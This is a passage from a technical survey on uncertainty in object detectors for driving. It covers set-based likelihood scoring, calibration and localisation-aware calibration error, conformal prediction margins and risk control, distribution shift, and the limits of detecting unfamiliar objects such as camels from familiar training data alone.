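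The number of possible matchings grows very quickly with the number of objects, so Hess and colleagues sum only the 25 most probable ones. They build $\lambda$ from detections with an existence probability below 0.1. They also found that replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which gives large errors more probability, considerably lowered the negative log-likelihood for every detector.

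They compared Harakeh and Waslander's detectors with versions trained further on the set-based likelihood itself. The results are for COCO, with PDQ measured at the confidence threshold that gives the best F1 score.

| Detector | Training rule | Set-based cost (lower is better) | PDQ | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Energy score | 120.3 | 26.2% | 40.7% |
| DETR | Log-likelihood per box | 152.1 | 11.3% | 37.6% |
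| DETR | Set-based likelihood | 124.2 | 27.1% | 38.9% |
| RetinaNet | Energy score | 127.7 | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| RetinaNet | Log-likelihood per box | 126.9 | 18.5% | 35.1% |
| RetinaNet | Set-based likelihood | 121.0 | 25.1% | 36.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Energy score | 140.5 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Log-likelihood per box | 139.1 | 28.2% | 37.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Set-based likelihood | 117.8 | 19.9% | 32.6% |

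The two measures differ most on Faster R-CNN. Its first two versions have the highest PDQ but are among the worst by set-based cost, even though Hess and colleagues left out detections whose cost was infinite. The version trained on the set-based likelihood has the lowest cost of all but also the lowest mAP. It relies on the function for missed objects to account for many of the objects, and that function happens to describe them well.

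A detector that misses many objects can therefore still get a good set-based score if it predicts its misses accurately. For uses that require finding as many objects as possible, Hess and colleagues suggest the RetinaNet trained with the energy score, despite its higher cost.

Neither measure accounts for unfamiliar objects. As with unknown precision, a box on an unannotated camel counts as a false detection. The function for missed objects covers only known classes, since it is built from the detector's low-confidence predictions.

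### Does the variance grow on unfamiliar objects?

The variance probably will not reveal a badly placed box on an unfamiliar object. The variance branch learns the typical size of errors on known objects. If a camel's features resemble a horse's, the branch may predict a standard deviation typical for a horse. Suppose it predicts 5 pixels for a box edge that cuts off the camel's head and neck and is off by 50 pixels. The error is then ten standard deviations, and a planner that relied on the predicted range would leave far too little room.

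Harakeh and Waslander came closest to testing this. They ran their detectors on 1,852 OpenImages photographs containing none of the 80 COCO classes, apparently the same photographs that the VOS benchmark later used. They compared the false detections on these photographs with those on COCO and on OpenImages photographs of known classes. The predicted box distributions were widest on the photographs of unfamiliar objects and narrowest on COCO, whichever training rule they used. The source of the photographs cannot explain the whole increase, because the unfamiliar objects and one of the two sets of known classes both come from OpenImages.

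But the test measured only the width of the distributions, not the error of the boxes. The false detections had no true box to compare with, so the result doesn't show that the worst boxes had the widest distributions. Box size may also have contributed, since errors in pixels tend to be larger for larger boxes.

Recent studies measure the error but use known classes. In *Ev-YOLO*, Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8 to output evidence for each of the 16 bins instead of a probability, using the evidential formula described earlier for classes. They trained on KITTI, a driving dataset, and also tested on nuScenes, which was recorded elsewhere, and MUSES, which has severe weather. A detection counted as correct if its IoU with an object was at least 0.5. The AUROC below shows how well box uncertainty, measured by the entropy over the bins, separates incorrect detections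 from correct ones.

| Detector | KITTI | nuScenes | MUSES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv8 | 79.1% | 88.5% | 82.8% |
| Ev-YOLO | 94.4% | 97.9% | 98.2% |

Box uncertainty thus became a better indicator of errors when the surroundings changed, but Ev-YOLO's average precision, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, fell from 86.3% on KITTI to 6.7% on MUSES. The incorrect detections also include boxes that contain no object, which may be easier to recognise than boxes that cut off part of one. The test covered only cars and pedestrians.

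*RiO-DETRv2* (2026), a detector for rotated boxes, gives a more direct comparison because it includes only detections matched to an object. Among these, wider predicted distributions went with larger errors, again on known classes. It also shows that uncertainty can grow without the box becoming less accurate. As an object becomes nearly square, its orientation becomes ambiguous and the predicted angle more uncertain, but the IoU hardly changes.

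*EvCenterNet* (Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues, 2023) trained a detector with box uncertainty on KITTI and tested it on two other driving datasets, which it described as "out-of-distribution". That term can make this evidence look stronger than it is, because a new city or camera tests covariate shift rather than the detector's response to an unfamiliar object such as a camel.

### Boxes in three dimensions

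A vehicle plans in metres, so the uncertainty of a three-dimensional box is more useful to it than an error in pixels. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) predicted variances for the centre, size and direction of each box, using a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one. They measured how far, on average, the share of true values that fell inside the predicted intervals differed from the expected share.

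Their results do not confirm a general advantage for the energy score. For the centre of the box, the camera detector's gap was 6.9% with the energy score and 4.4% with a loss equivalent to the Gaussian log-likelihood. The lidar detector did better with the energy score, at 3.4% against 4.7%. When the researchers corrupted the sensor data, for example with simulated snow, the camera detector's gaps widened to 8.2% and 5.1%.

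Beemelmanns and colleagues also adjusted the variances according to how closely an object's internal features resembled those of correctly detected training objects. This could in principle widen the range for an unfamiliar object such as a camel. On corrupted data, the camera detector's gap for the centre was only slightly smaller with this adjustment (3.5%) than with recalibration that ignored the features (3.8%). The measurements include only boxes matched to an object of a known class by the distance between their centres, so they exclude detections too far off to match.

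Research on unfamiliar objects in lidar data has mostly focused on whether an object is familiar. *HD-OOD3D* (2024) defines the task as adding an OOD score to every predicted box. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains a small network to separate familiar from unfamiliar detections, using known objects rescaled to unusual sizes as the unfamiliar examples. Such a score might flag a camel as unfamiliar, but it would not indicate whether the box ends half a metre short of its head.

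A badly placed box can also make it harder to detect that an object is unfamiliar. Görnhardt and colleagues randomly shifted the corners of predicted boxes and measured the effect on RONIN, the method that repaints an object as its predicted class. At a noise level of 0.5, the share of unfamiliar objects that RONIN accepted as familiar rose by 6.8 percentage points.

There is little direct evidence on box variance for unfamiliar objects. None of these studies compares the predicted variance with the actual error on annotated examples of such objects, in two dimensions or three. This test is feasible in images because FindMeIfYouCan already has human-drawn boxes around thousands of unfamiliar objects. The test would need a looser matching rule than the usual IoU of 0.5, which would discard the worst boxes before anyone could check whether their variance was large.

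## Calibration and conformal guarantees

A confidence of 0.8 or a standard deviation of 5 pixels is useful to a vehicle only if it reflects how often, or by how much, the detector is wrong. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which developers check on labelled images. Conformal prediction uses labelled images to set a margin or threshold with a proven limit on its error rate. Both rely on later objects resembling the labelled ones, so they may be unreliable for unfamiliar objects.

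### Stated probabilities and observed frequencies

Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, call a detector calibrated if

$$P(Y = y \mid \hat p) = \hat p_y$$

for every class $y$, including background. Here $\hat p$ is the list of class probabilities for a box and $Y$ is its true class. Of all the boxes with a probability of 0.2 for "pedestrian", 20% should contain a pedestrian.

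Many studies check calibration only for the highest probability for each box. Huseljic and colleagues argue that a detector can look calibrated by this test while its other probabilities are wrong. If a box has 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "e-scooter rider", a car needs both numbers to be right, because pedestrians and e-scooter riders move at different speeds.

For a box coordinate, calibration means that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. *Calibrating Uncertainties in Object Localization Task* (Phan, Salay and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a network that used Monte Carlo dropout to draw boxes around the faces of cats and dogs. For the right edge, the 40% interval contained only 20% of the true positions, while the 60% interval contained 80%. The intervals were therefore too narrow at the 40% level and too wide at the 60% level.

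Recalibration corrects such errors without retraining the detector. Phan and colleagues used held-out images to learn a curve that converts each predicted probability into the observed frequency. This reduced the mean squared gap between the two from 0.027 to 0.00027. In *Can We Trust You?* (2019), Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues found similar miscalibration in a lidar detector and also reduced it by recalibration.

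Calibration does not ensure that confidence scores separate correct detections from wrong ones. If 60% of a detector's boxes are correct and it gives every box a confidence of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which boxes are wrong. A proper scoring rule would rate an equally well-calibrated detector higher if its confidence varied between boxes.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for small boxes

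Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.80.

| Boxes | Detections | Correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Small | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The detector is calibrated overall, but it is underconfident about large boxes and overconfident about small ones. Distant objects usually have small boxes, so a driving system that relied on the overall calibration would overestimate how often its detections of them are correct. The same can happen across classes, if "car" detections are correct more often than their confidence scores indicate and "bicycle" detections less often.

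Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, examined how calibration varies with an object's position in the image and developed recalibration methods that account for position. He also found that recalibrating class confidence and box uncertainty significantly improved object tracking across video frames.

Splitting the data into more groups reveals more calibration errors but leaves fewer examples in each group. No split of familiar data can check a detector's confidence on unfamiliar objects. For example, if a detector's classes include horses and cows but not camels, the correct probability of every class is zero when it sees a camel. The detector can pass every test on horses and cows and still label the camel "horse" with 0.93 confidence.

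### Counting localisation in the calibration error

The expected calibration error summarises miscalibration in one number. To compute it, testers sort detections into bins by confidence and average the gap between mean confidence and precision across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of detections. For detectors, this definition does not specify how accurate a box must be to count as correct. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box that barely passes counts as much as a perfect one.

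Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore multiply precision by the average IoU of the correct boxes. For one class, their localisation-aware calibration error is

$$\text{LaECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{25} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\left|\,\bar p_j - \text{precision}_j \times \overline{\text{IoU}}_j\,\right|,$$

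where $n_j$ of the $n$ detections fall into bin $j$ and $\bar p_j$ is their average confidence. The final figure is the average over all classes, so common classes do not dominate it.

Suppose the detections in one bin have an average confidence of 0.90, a precision of 0.80 and an average IoU of 0.75. The ordinary calibration gap is confidence minus precision, or 0.10. The localisation-aware gap first multiplies precision by IoU, which gives 0.90 − (0.80 × 0.75) = 0.30. An average confidence of 0.60 would remove this larger gap.

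Oksuz and colleagues trained detectors on COCO and tested them on photographs of the same classes from another dataset, Objects365. Faster R-CNN had a calibration error of 43.3%. Fitting a linear recalibration for each class on COCO validation images lowered this to 17.7%. The same method slightly raised the error of ATSS, a one-stage detector, from 15.7% to 16.8%. ATSS already combines its class confidence with an estimate of localisation quality, so its scores needed less correction.

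A detector can lower this error by adding boxes that have zero confidence and contain no object. Such boxes are perfectly calibrated, so adding as many of them as there are original detections halves the error. This matters because ATSS returned about 86 detections per COCO image, while the images contain 7.3 annotated objects on average. Oksuz and colleagues therefore remove low-confidence detections before measuring calibration.

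Researchers still disagree on how to measure calibration in detectors. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, criticise the common practice of reporting calibration error alongside average precision. *Beyond Classification* (2023) proposes a different estimate of the error, which uses density estimation and can also be minimised during training.

Like AUROC and FPR95, all of these measures leave out ignored objects.

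### Letting a detector reject an image

Oksuz and colleagues also designed a test in which the detector may reject a whole image. It should accept images that contain objects of known classes, including moderately corrupted images, and reject images that contain no such objects. The test does not penalize the detector for rejecting severely corrupted images.

Their baseline computes an image's uncertainty as the average of $1 - p$ over its three most confident detections, where $p$ is each detection's confidence. They chose the threshold without unfamiliar images by blacking out the annotated objects in familiar images and treating the results as unfamiliar.

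With Faster R-CNN, this simple score had an AUROC of 94.1% across 110,000 unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 99.8% for house numbers, 97.6% for iNaturalist images of plants and animals, and 83.7% for other objects from Objects365. The familiar test images in the last comparison also came from Objects365, so that result could not be due just to differences between datasets.

The test does not cover a familiar street with one unfamiliar object in it. If three cars have confidences of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the image's uncertainty is 0.03, and a typical threshold would accept the image regardless of how the detector handles a camel between them. The method may also reject an empty road when nothing is wrong, because the road resembles a training image with its objects blacked out.

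The overall measure is the harmonic mean of three results, so it is low if any one of them is low. Deformable DETR, the best detector on everyday images, scored 43.5%. It scored 88.9% for rejecting the right images, but its poor detection quality, 41.7% on clean images and 29.6% on corrupted ones, lowered the overall score.

Calibration worsened less than accuracy when the images were corrupted. The next table compares recalibrated Faster R-CNN detectors on clean images and on versions with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The detection error combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. Lower is better in every column.

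| Known classes from | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted | Detection error, clean | Detection error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 17.3% | 18.1% | 74.9% | 84.4% |
| NuImages | 9.5% | 7.2% | 73.1% | 83.0% |

The detectors got much worse at detecting objects, yet one became better calibrated. This is probably because a detector in fog returns fewer boxes and gives them lower confidence, so its confidence can still match how often the remaining boxes are correct. The option to reject severely corrupted images may also have helped.

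Other shifts can damage calibration. Huseljic and colleagues cite large image-classification tests in which uncertainty estimates became worse as the data changed. *Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift* adds a calibration term to the training loss to address the problem in detectors. A calibration error measured under one set of conditions therefore can't be assumed to hold under another, and a low error does not show that a detector still finds the objects.

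### A margin from 99 errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval with guaranteed coverage, which is the probability that the interval contains the true value. It works with any detector. For example, a developer could use it to get an interval that contains the true left edge of a box at least 90% of the time.

1. Take 99 labelled objects that played no part in training, and run the detector on them.
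2. For each object, record the distance in pixels between the predicted and the true left edge.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest as the margin.
4. For a new object, add and subtract this margin from the predicted edge.

If the 90th smallest error is 12 pixels and the detector places a new edge at 400, the interval runs from 388 to 412.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the 99 calibration errors and the new error are equally likely. If no two errors are equal, the new one is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It fits within the margin if it is among the 90 smallest of the 100, so

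$$P(e_{100} \le e_{(90)}) = \frac{90}{100},$$

where $e_{(90)}$ is the 90th smallest calibration error. Ties can only increase this probability. For $n$ calibration errors and an error rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error with rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and the same argument gives a coverage of $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

The proof does not assume that errors follow a bell curve or that the detector is accurate, but an inaccurate detector gets a wide margin.

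A box has four edges, and four separate 10% failure rates could add up to 40%. The Bonferroni correction gives each edge a quarter of the allowed rate, or 2.5%. The rank is then $\lceil 100 \times 0.975 \rceil = 98$, so each edge uses its 98th smallest error as its margin. The chance that at least one edge falls outside its margin is at most 4 × 2.5% = 10%. With fewer than 39 calibration errors, the required rank would exceed the number of errors, and no finite margin would be guaranteed to meet this limit.

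*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this split. The split is more conservative than necessary when errors occur together. If all four edges always failed on the same objects, the 90th smallest error would be enough for each edge.

The 10% rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new objects. With 99 calibration errors, a margin's coverage typically varies by about 3 percentage points around 90%, and with 999 by about 1 point. A developer who has only one calibration set may want more certainty. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), which covers systems that find the object a phrase describes, chooses a stricter threshold so that the coverage holds with at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration data.

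The guarantee is also an average over objects, so small boxes can again have lower coverage than large ones. Developers can calibrate each class or size separately if they have enough examples. No method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual image without further assumptions about the data.

### Boxes with guaranteed coverage

Choosing a margin by class requires knowing the object's class, which the detector may get wrong. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) therefore first compute a set of labels that contains the true one with 99% probability, then use the largest margin for any label in the set. If the set contains "car" and "bus" and the bus margin is larger, at 30 pixels, the box gets a 30-pixel margin.

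The label step may fail for up to 1% of objects and the box step for up to 10%, so both succeed for at least 89%. Label sets contained four classes or fewer on average. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* notes that smaller label sets give tighter boxes.

Timans and colleagues compared the box step alone with two common uncertainty methods on COCO. They aimed for 90% of objects to have all four edges inside their intervals.

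| Method | Detector | Coverage | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Five Faster R-CNNs | 21% | 12.3 pixels |
| Gaussian YOLO | YOLOv3 | 8% | 7.0 pixels |
| Conformal, fixed margin | Faster R-CNN | 88% | 55.5 pixels |
| Conformal, fixed margin | YOLOv3 | 88% | 61.7 pixels |
| Conformal, fixed margin | DETR | 88% | 45.3 pixels |
| Conformal, fixed margin | Sparse R-CNN | 89% | 41.9 pixels |

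The conformal intervals came within 2 points of the target, which is about how much the results varied between trials. The other two methods were far off. Four independent 90% intervals would all contain the true values about 66% of the time, so having to cover every edge explains only part of their failure.

Achieving coverage required wide intervals. An interval of 55 pixels for each edge is wider than a 32 × 32 pixel box, the largest that COCO counts as small, so it gives little information about where a small object ends. On BDD100K, fixed margins also covered large objects too rarely. Scaling the margin by the disagreement within an ensemble balanced the coverage better, but made the intervals slightly wider on average.

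The guarantee applies only to objects that the detector found with an IoU of at least 0.5, so it excludes missed objects and the least accurate boxes.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, include missed objects by calibrating the confidence threshold as well. Their method builds on conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of a yes-or-no error. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration image $i$, between 0 and 1, when the setting is $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps more boxes or widens them. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

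$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1\right) \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 is the worst possible loss on the new image. With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the total loss can be at most 9. If each image has a loss of either 0 or 1, at least 90 of them must have a loss of 0, as in the example with the left edge.

The sequential version first sets the confidence threshold so that the detector rarely keeps fewer boxes than there are annotated objects. It then sets the margin and the size of the label sets, using a slightly stricter confidence threshold than the one in operation. The stricter threshold leaves fewer boxes, so the calibration losses tend to be larger and the final settings more conservative. The box loss pairs every annotated object with its closest remaining box, so a missed pedestrian counts as an error unless the margin enlarges another box enough to contain the pedestrian.

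Andéol and colleagues calibrated DETR on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on another 2,500, with a 5% limit on box errors. The measured error rates were close to the limit. When the box had to contain the whole object, its sides grew by an average factor of 1.58, or about 2.5 times the area. When the limit applied only to the uncovered share of each object's area, the factor was 1.06. The detector kept 26.4 boxes per image with the stricter rule for the number of boxes and 18.9 with a looser one.

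These box sizes depend on how the method pairs objects with boxes. The table shows the best result for each pairing rule, with box and label errors each limited to 5%.

| Pairing rule | Growth of box sides | Classes per label set |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| By class probability | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| By a mixture of both | 1.40 | 8.7 |

Pairing by position gives tight boxes, but the label sets contain over half of the 80 COCO classes, while pairing by class probability gives precise labels with boxes that could fill the image. A mixture of the two is the only usable compromise here, although its set of nine possible classes is still vague.

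The method limits missed objects but not false detections. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as $\lambda$ grows, but precision can go up or down as a larger $\lambda$ makes the detector keep more boxes. The limit on missed objects also covers only annotated classes, so missing a camel adds nothing to the loss if camels aren't annotated.

*TriCCOT* (2026), a detector for use on board spacecraft, uses conformal margins to adjust each side of a proposed box separately before classifying its contents, so that the crop does not cut off part of the object. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) returns several possible outlines of an object. For vehicles, its target is a 90% chance that at least one outline has an IoU above 0.842 with the true one.

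### A limit on false alarms but not on misses

The same ranking argument applies to warnings about unfamiliar objects. The rank $u$ that PLUM gives each box is a conformal p-value, and the 5% limit on its false alarms is one case of the bound

$$P(u \le \alpha) \le \alpha,$$

which holds for any familiar box that is exchangeable with the reference boxes.

The conformal bound on false alarms holds even when the score is useless. If a program ignored the image and gave every box a random number, ranking the numbers and applying a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 5% of familiar boxes, which satisfies the bound. It would also flag only about 5% of unfamiliar objects, such as camels, and the rest would pass as familiar.

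The test catches more unfamiliar objects when the score separates them better from familiar ones. Lee and colleagues point out that FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar objects that the test misses at a threshold of 0.05. Two scores can therefore have the same limit on false alarms but very different FPR95 values.

To limit misses in the same way, developers would need a calibration set of unfamiliar objects exchangeable with those the system will meet. A set of camels and giraffes could support a guarantee about other camels and giraffes in the same proportions, but not about a fallen ladder. The available guarantee covers false alarms because boxes around familiar objects are easy to collect.

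A 5% false alarm rate can still be too high. With ten familiar boxes per frame and 30 frames per second, it allows an average of 15 false alarms per second. A stricter threshold misses more unfamiliar objects. It also needs more data, because the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of reference boxes in a size group. With 99 reference boxes, no p-value can be below 0.01, and a threshold of 0.001 requires at least 999.

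### Correlated frames

A calibration set of 9,900 video frames may come from only 99 drives. Frames from one drive show the same cars, weather and road, so their errors tend to be alike, and they are therefore not exchangeable with frames from a new drive.

The average coverage across many drives may still be close to 90%, whether one frame in ten fails on every drive or one drive in ten fails from beginning to end. The second case is far more dangerous because the car gets no good frames to correct the bad ones.

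One remedy is to treat a whole drive as a single example. The developer records the largest error in each of 99 drives and uses the 90th smallest as the margin. If the drives are exchangeable, there is a 90% probability that the margin holds for every frame of a new drive. This margin is usually much wider than one for single frames.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) calibrates a monitor of safety conditions on 1,066 whole traffic scenarios, each 8.8 seconds long, and tests it on 567 others. Coverage stayed above the 90% target for every condition. Both sets were drawn at random from the same part of one dataset, so the test did not include a new region or season.

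Detections within one image depend on each other too. Lee and colleagues also warn that PLUM takes its reference boxes from images on which the detector was trained, so these boxes may not be exchangeable with new ones. They prove a second bound that allows for this:

$$P(u \le \alpha) \le \alpha + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how much more often new familiar boxes get low scores than the reference boxes do. If 5% of reference boxes but 8% of new familiar boxes fall below the threshold, $\delta$ must be at least 3 percentage points. Measuring it requires labelled familiar boxes from the new conditions.

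### When conditions change

Suppose the left-edge errors follow a bell curve in daylight, and a calibrated margin of 12 pixels covers 90% of objects. If errors are twice as large at night, the same margin covers only about 59%. The calibration set would not reveal this. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the conformal detection studies it reviews all assume exchangeable calibration and test images. The one study it found on adverse driving conditions reports coverage only for all conditions combined, which could hide such a failure.

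A shift can also make intervals too wide. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tested forecasts of vehicle motion. After calibration on vehicles slower than 5 metres per second, the intervals covered 99.8% of the faster ones, against a target of 90%. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but the result depends on fast vehicles being easier to predict. A shift towards harder cases would probably have lowered the coverage.

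Some guarantees still hold when the data changes in particular ways. Hodge and colleagues define label shift as a change in how common each class is, but not in how it looks. Calibrating each class separately, as Timans and colleagues do, gives guarantees that still hold if bicycles are more common in a city than in the calibration set, but not if they look different.

The most direct repair is to recalibrate in the new conditions. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes* also tested pedestrian forecasts on five scenes absent from training, using half of each scene for calibration and the other half for testing. Average coverage was 90.9%. This approach works only after someone has collected data with known outcomes from the new place.

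Weighted conformal prediction reuses the old data by giving more weight to examples that resemble the new conditions. If 10% of the calibration images show night scenes but half of the new ones do, each night error gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each daytime error a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The guarantee then holds under covariate shift, provided the weights are correct, but developers have to estimate them, which is hard for images. If the calibration set contains no images of snow or camels, no weighting can account for them.

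Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the error rate after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and widens the next interval, while each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance at one miss for every nine successes.

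This does not require exchangeability. After 10,000 predictions, the overall miss rate is within about one percentage point of 10%, regardless of the order in which conditions change. But this bound applies only to the long-run average, so many of the misses could occur in the first seconds in a fog bank, before the intervals have widened.

The method also needs the true value soon after each prediction. A forecasting system gets it automatically by observing where the pedestrian goes, but nobody draws the correct box for a detector in a car after it makes a prediction. A lidar measurement at closer range might sometimes replace that box, though it could correct the intervals only for objects the detector had already found.

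## What can and cannot be learned from familiar data alone

Conformal calibration can limit false alarms with any score, but how many unfamiliar objects a system catches depends on the score. Many of the scores described so far come from networks trained only on familiar data. Li and colleagues argue that no formula can make such scores reliable, because these networks are trained to tell known classes apart, not to recognise anything else. Their objection to epistemic uncertainty is part of this broader argument.

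### What a classifier has reason to learn

A classifier lowers its loss by separating its classes, so training does not push it to learn features that do not help separate them. A network trained only to distinguish horses from cars could rely on legs and wheels.

An unfamiliar object may share the features a network uses to recognize familiar ones. A camel has legs and no wheels, so a network that relies on those features would classify it as a horse, and its features and class probabilities would resemble a horse's. If the network never learned to represent humps, no formula applied to its features can use the hump to tell the camel from a horse.

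Li and colleagues say that feature distance and confidence scores measure the wrong things. Feature distance measures whether an object's features are unusual, and confidence measures whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. An object can belong to none of the known classes even when its features are not unusual and the network is not unsure.

To demonstrate this, they trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified about 95% of test images correctly. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, was about as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

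A network can also have low confidence on familiar objects. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the dataset's classes, so a network has good reason to be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the 1,000 in the standard ImageNet dataset. Scores based on class outputs separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%.

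The three-class network is an extreme case, since it can tell cats from vehicles without learning much about animals. A detector that has to separate horses, cows and sheep must learn finer details, some of which may also distinguish a camel from these animals. The argument shows that a score is not guaranteed to reveal an unfamiliar object, which is consistent with AUROCs above 90% on some benchmarks.

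### How much information the features contain

A poor result could mean that the features lack the necessary information or that the score uses it badly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They then tested it on new images from the same two sources, an advantage no real monitor has.

Li and colleagues did this with networks trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet-OOD, textures and photographs of plants and animals as the unfamiliar data. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error. With the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2, this error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

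A linear test is not enough to call the oracle's shortfall "irreducible". Suppose a single feature is close to 0 for familiar objects, while half of the unfamiliar objects have a value of −5 and the other half +5. A linear classifier can only rank objects by this value, so its AUROC is about 50%, even though distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. The oracle's shortfall is evidence that information is missing, but another kind of classifier might reduce the shortfall.

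Flaws in a benchmark can also look like limits of a method. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a similar gap between an oracle and ordinary scores on other data, but it also found that one benchmark had included a training class among its unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

### Why the useful features change from one object to another

The best ordinary scores in Li and colleagues' tests stayed well below the oracle. Much of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to the particular unfamiliar objects and added noise to the distance.

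Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar objects. Camels differ from familiar objects by 3 standard deviations in the first feature and resemble them in the other 99. Fallen ladders differ by 3 standard deviations in the second feature instead.

| Features used for the distance | AUROC, camels | AUROC, ladders |
|---|---|---|
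| All 100 | 67% | 67% |
| Only the first | 97% | 50% |
| Only the second | 50% | 97% |

Using only one of the two features works very well for one unfamiliar object and not at all for the other. Familiar data cannot show which feature to use, because both look the same on familiar objects.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They used familiar and unfamiliar images together to compute principal components, the directions in which features vary most, and kept the number of components that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, with one transformer network, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals.

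Combining feature distance with confidence helped on textures but did not consistently help on the other sets. When both scores depend on the same uninformative features, combining them adds no new information.

### Modelling the familiar data directly

A generative model learns the distribution of familiar images rather than how to separate classes, so it seems to avoid the problem. Many such models can assign each image a likelihood, or probability density. One would expect a model trained on horses and cars to assign a low likelihood to an image of a camel.

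But density alone does not determine whether an image is unfamiliar. Let $p_F(x)$ be the density of image $x$ among familiar images, $p_U(x)$ its density among unfamiliar ones, and $\pi$ the share of unfamiliar images. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p_U(x)}{p_F(x)}.$$

The generative model estimates only $p_F$. If an image is rare among familiar images but even rarer among unfamiliar ones, it is probably familiar despite its low likelihood.

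Li and colleagues give an example in which one measurement follows a bell curve around 0 for familiar data and around 2 for unfamiliar data, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred at 0 fits the familiar data perfectly, and its likelihood detects unfamiliar data with an AUROC of 86%. A model centred at −10 reaches 92% despite fitting the familiar data very poorly, because it gives smaller values a higher likelihood, which happens to be the best ranking here. If the unfamiliar data were centred at −2 instead, the same model would do far worse than chance.

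Unfamiliar images can even get a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Suppose a model generates images of 100 pixels, drawing each pixel's value independently from the same bell curve centred on medium grey. The most likely single image is plain grey, with a density about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times that of a typical image. Yet the model would almost never produce anything close to plain grey, because vastly more of the possible images are far from it than close to it. A simple unfamiliar image can get a higher likelihood than typical familiar images for the same reason.

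Density also depends on how a program stores the data. If a brightness value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 0.1 and 0.9 have equal density. If the program stores the square of the value instead, they become 0.01 and 0.81, with densities of about 5 and 0.56. The ratio $p_U/p_F$ stays the same because, at each value, squaring changes $p_U$ and $p_F$ by the same factor.

One proposed fix is to check whether an image is typical rather than likely. A plain grey image is atypical when measured by total deviation from grey, but typical when measured by average brightness. The right choice of measure still depends on the unfamiliar objects.

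Experiments support the concern. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP, a model that computes image densities, on photographs of faces. Versions that fitted the faces poorly were bad at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but detection also eventually got worse as the fit kept improving. A newer model, the Diffusion Transformer, was trained on ImageNet. Using its loss as a detection score worked reasonably well for photographs of plants and animals but failed badly for textures. The model could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy versions without having trained on them, evidently because it had learned general image structure that textures share with ImageNet photographs.

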